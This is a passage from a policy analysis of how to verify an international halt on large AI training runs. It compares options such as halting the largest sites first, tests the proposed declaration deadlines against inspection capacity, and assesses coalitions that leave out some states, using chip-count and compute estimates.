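Supporters of starting with a partial count can also argue that a hidden reserve can do more damage the longer the count takes. Koopmanschap and Barten put a rough upper bound of a million H100-equivalents on the largest hidden cluster. In 120 days, a cluster that size could perform about 4 × 10^27 operations, enough for four runs at the highest limit. The five leading developers used 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which could perform 2.5 × 10^28 operations in the same time. So even in this bad case, an immediate halt would cut training to about a sixth of what those five companies could otherwise do.

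Whether this is reassuring depends on what a party fears. If it fears that anyone will build a dangerous model, it gains from the reduction. If it mainly fears a rival getting ahead, it may prefer leading a race over a halt in which an unknown violator does the remaining sixth. Much of the disagreement about whether to halt before the count is finished comes from this difference in fears.

A party that has stopped still owns its chips and can start again. Colossus 2 alone could repeat four months of secret work by a million hidden chips in less than three months. This ability to catch up limits the value of cheating, but only if somebody discovers the cheating. Keeping the chips also makes an open violation easier. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state could break out of the agreement quickly while its chips exist, whereas rebuilding a destroyed chip industry might take a decade or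 more.

Another weakness of halting first is that once other governments have stopped training, one with an incomplete declaration has little reason to complete it quickly. The agreement therefore needs a date on which the others may resume training if that government has not explained the gaps.

### Halting the largest sites first

The parties could also start with the sites they already know about. Owners would stop large training runs there immediately, with inspectors watching, while the count continued at smaller sites.

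Halting training at the five American hyperscalers first would cover a large part of the world's AI accelerators with few decisions. Epoch AI estimates that these companies' share rose from 63% in early 2024 to about 71% at the end of 2025. Inspectors could use the companies' own records to find most of those chips. Scher and colleagues also think that intelligence agencies probably already know where large AI data centers are. Stopping a run doesn't require moving or destroying anything, so the companies could resume quickly if the next stage failed.

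But a first stage limited to sites above 200,000 H100-equivalents would stop work at many American sites and perhaps at none in China, which the US government is unlikely to accept. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. Each country could instead halt enough of its largest sites to cover an agreed share of its estimated stock, such as half. China's sites are less well known, so this rule would require the Chinese government to disclose some of them at the start.

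Developers could also move their training to smaller sites between the stages. To prevent this, the training limit has to apply everywhere from the first day, even though inspectors can check only the largest sites at first and will reach smaller ones in later stages.

If the count shows more missing chips than expected, the parties can tighten the rules. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could change the training limit or the declaration cut-off immediately in an urgent case. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it.

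This order seems the most practical of the three, provided that shipments freeze at the same time. It stops the largest known runs without waiting for a perfect count, and it gives each party early evidence of how the others behave. Scher and colleagues also describe a slower political path to their agreement, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions later. Governments could start on that path now by collecting serial numbers from suppliers, whichever order they choose.

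### Are the deadlines realistic?

Scher and colleagues give each party 120 days after the agreement takes effect to locate its clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents, submit a register of them, and consolidate them in declared facilities. Parties must then provide updates at least every 90 days. The staged version of the plan starts with clusters of more than 100,000 chips, which have a ten-day deadline.

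The table compares the 120 days with the work involved, assuming inspectors work at the IAEA's pace, which would allow about 950 visits in that time.

| Task | Amount of work | Feasible in 120 days? |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting serial numbers from suppliers | A few large companies and many server makers | Probably, outside China |
| Collecting lists from large owners | Mostly automatic exports | Yes |
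| Visiting every site above 10 megawatts | 335–1,325 sites | Roughly |
| Visiting every cluster above 16 H100e | More than 10,000 sites | No, more than three years |
| Moving small clusters to larger sites | Perhaps 5,000 clusters | Doubtful |
| Explaining the remaining gaps | Old sales, scrapped and smuggled chips | No |

The estimate of 5,000 small clusters comes from the earlier assumption that clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents hold 1% of the stock. Governments must announce each move 14 days in advance, which leaves 106 of the 120 days for the moves, so about 47 clusters would have to move each day. The receiving data centers would also need roughly 200 megawatts of spare capacity. It would be easier to list these clusters within 120 days and move them over the following year.

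South Africa is the most useful comparison for the last task. Even with a cooperative government, inspectors there needed nearly two years to explain most of the discrepancy at one enrichment plant. The INF Treaty allowed only 60 days for its baseline inspections, but they covered a few thousand missiles at sites both sides had already listed.

Listing the largest clusters within the ten-day deadline would be tight but plausible. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's survey average about 160 megawatts, enough for roughly 100,000 H100s each, so much of the list is already public. An inspectorate as large as the IAEA's could make about 80 visits in ten days, but none exists for chips, and hiring and training one could take longer than the whole 120 days. The parties would have to start hiring before the agreement took effect, or borrow staff from national agencies.

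The deadlines offer little protection at the lowest training limit. About 240 H100s could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP within the 120 days, before the first register was complete.

### A coalition without every state

Some states will refuse to join, at least at first. If only the United States and China joined, about 18% of the stock would be elsewhere, going by Epoch AI's estimates from customs and production data. If the total stock is 20 million H100-equivalents, that is 3.6 million. A state that had not joined could use 80,000 of them to complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in a year without breaking any promise.

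If the coalition included the states where factories make the chips and their memory, it would still know the world total almost as well as it would under a universal agreement. The count therefore depends heavily on Taiwan and South Korea joining, even though they hold few of the chips. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the agency and the United States. They suggest a similar solution for chips.

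Member countries could use suppliers' export records to see how many chips went to each country outside the agreement, and require their own companies to report the chips they keep abroad. At the end of 2025, American companies had chips equivalent to at least 1.2 million H100s outside the United States. The companies could list these chips and stop training on them even if the host government refused inspections.

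The coalition could not distinguish chips held by non-members from chips hidden by members. Suppose factories made 20 million H100-equivalents and inspectors have verified 16 million in member states. If export records place 3.6 million outside the coalition, 400,000 are unexplained. Smugglers may have taken them to a non-member, or a member may be hiding them. Inspectors would need access to the non-members' data centers to find out.

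A coalition without China would be much weaker. If China's share is 10%, the coalition would have no access to 2 million H100-equivalents there, and it could only estimate how many more Huawei was making. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The count might not be finished by then. They expect the next competitor to need perhaps a couple of years if both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere.

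The draft therefore relies on pressure to deal with non-members. Members would stop exporting AI chips and manufacturing equipment to them, and could impose sanctions or take stronger measures against a state that tried to build superintelligence. An export ban would stop most of the growth in non-members' stocks, but they would keep the chips they already have. A coalition could reasonably begin a halt on this basis if those chips belonged to many unconnected owners, but the risk would be much larger if one hostile government controlled several hundred thousand of them.

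### What to have in hand on the first day

On the day the halt starts, a party should have:

- an agreed cut-off date that is already past, and the suppliers' serial numbers up to that date
- an upper estimate of the world stock, and of how many training runs the largest plausible hidden reserve could complete before the count ends
- a list of each other party's largest sites, with inspectors at the gates and the right to enter
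- a freeze on shipments in force, with inspectors at the main factories and warehouses
- a list of non-members, with the chips that suppliers' records place in each
- deadlines for the remaining declarations, and a period in which governments can correct mistakes without penalty
- an agreed size of unexplained gap that entitles it to resume training, and its own data centers in a condition to do so
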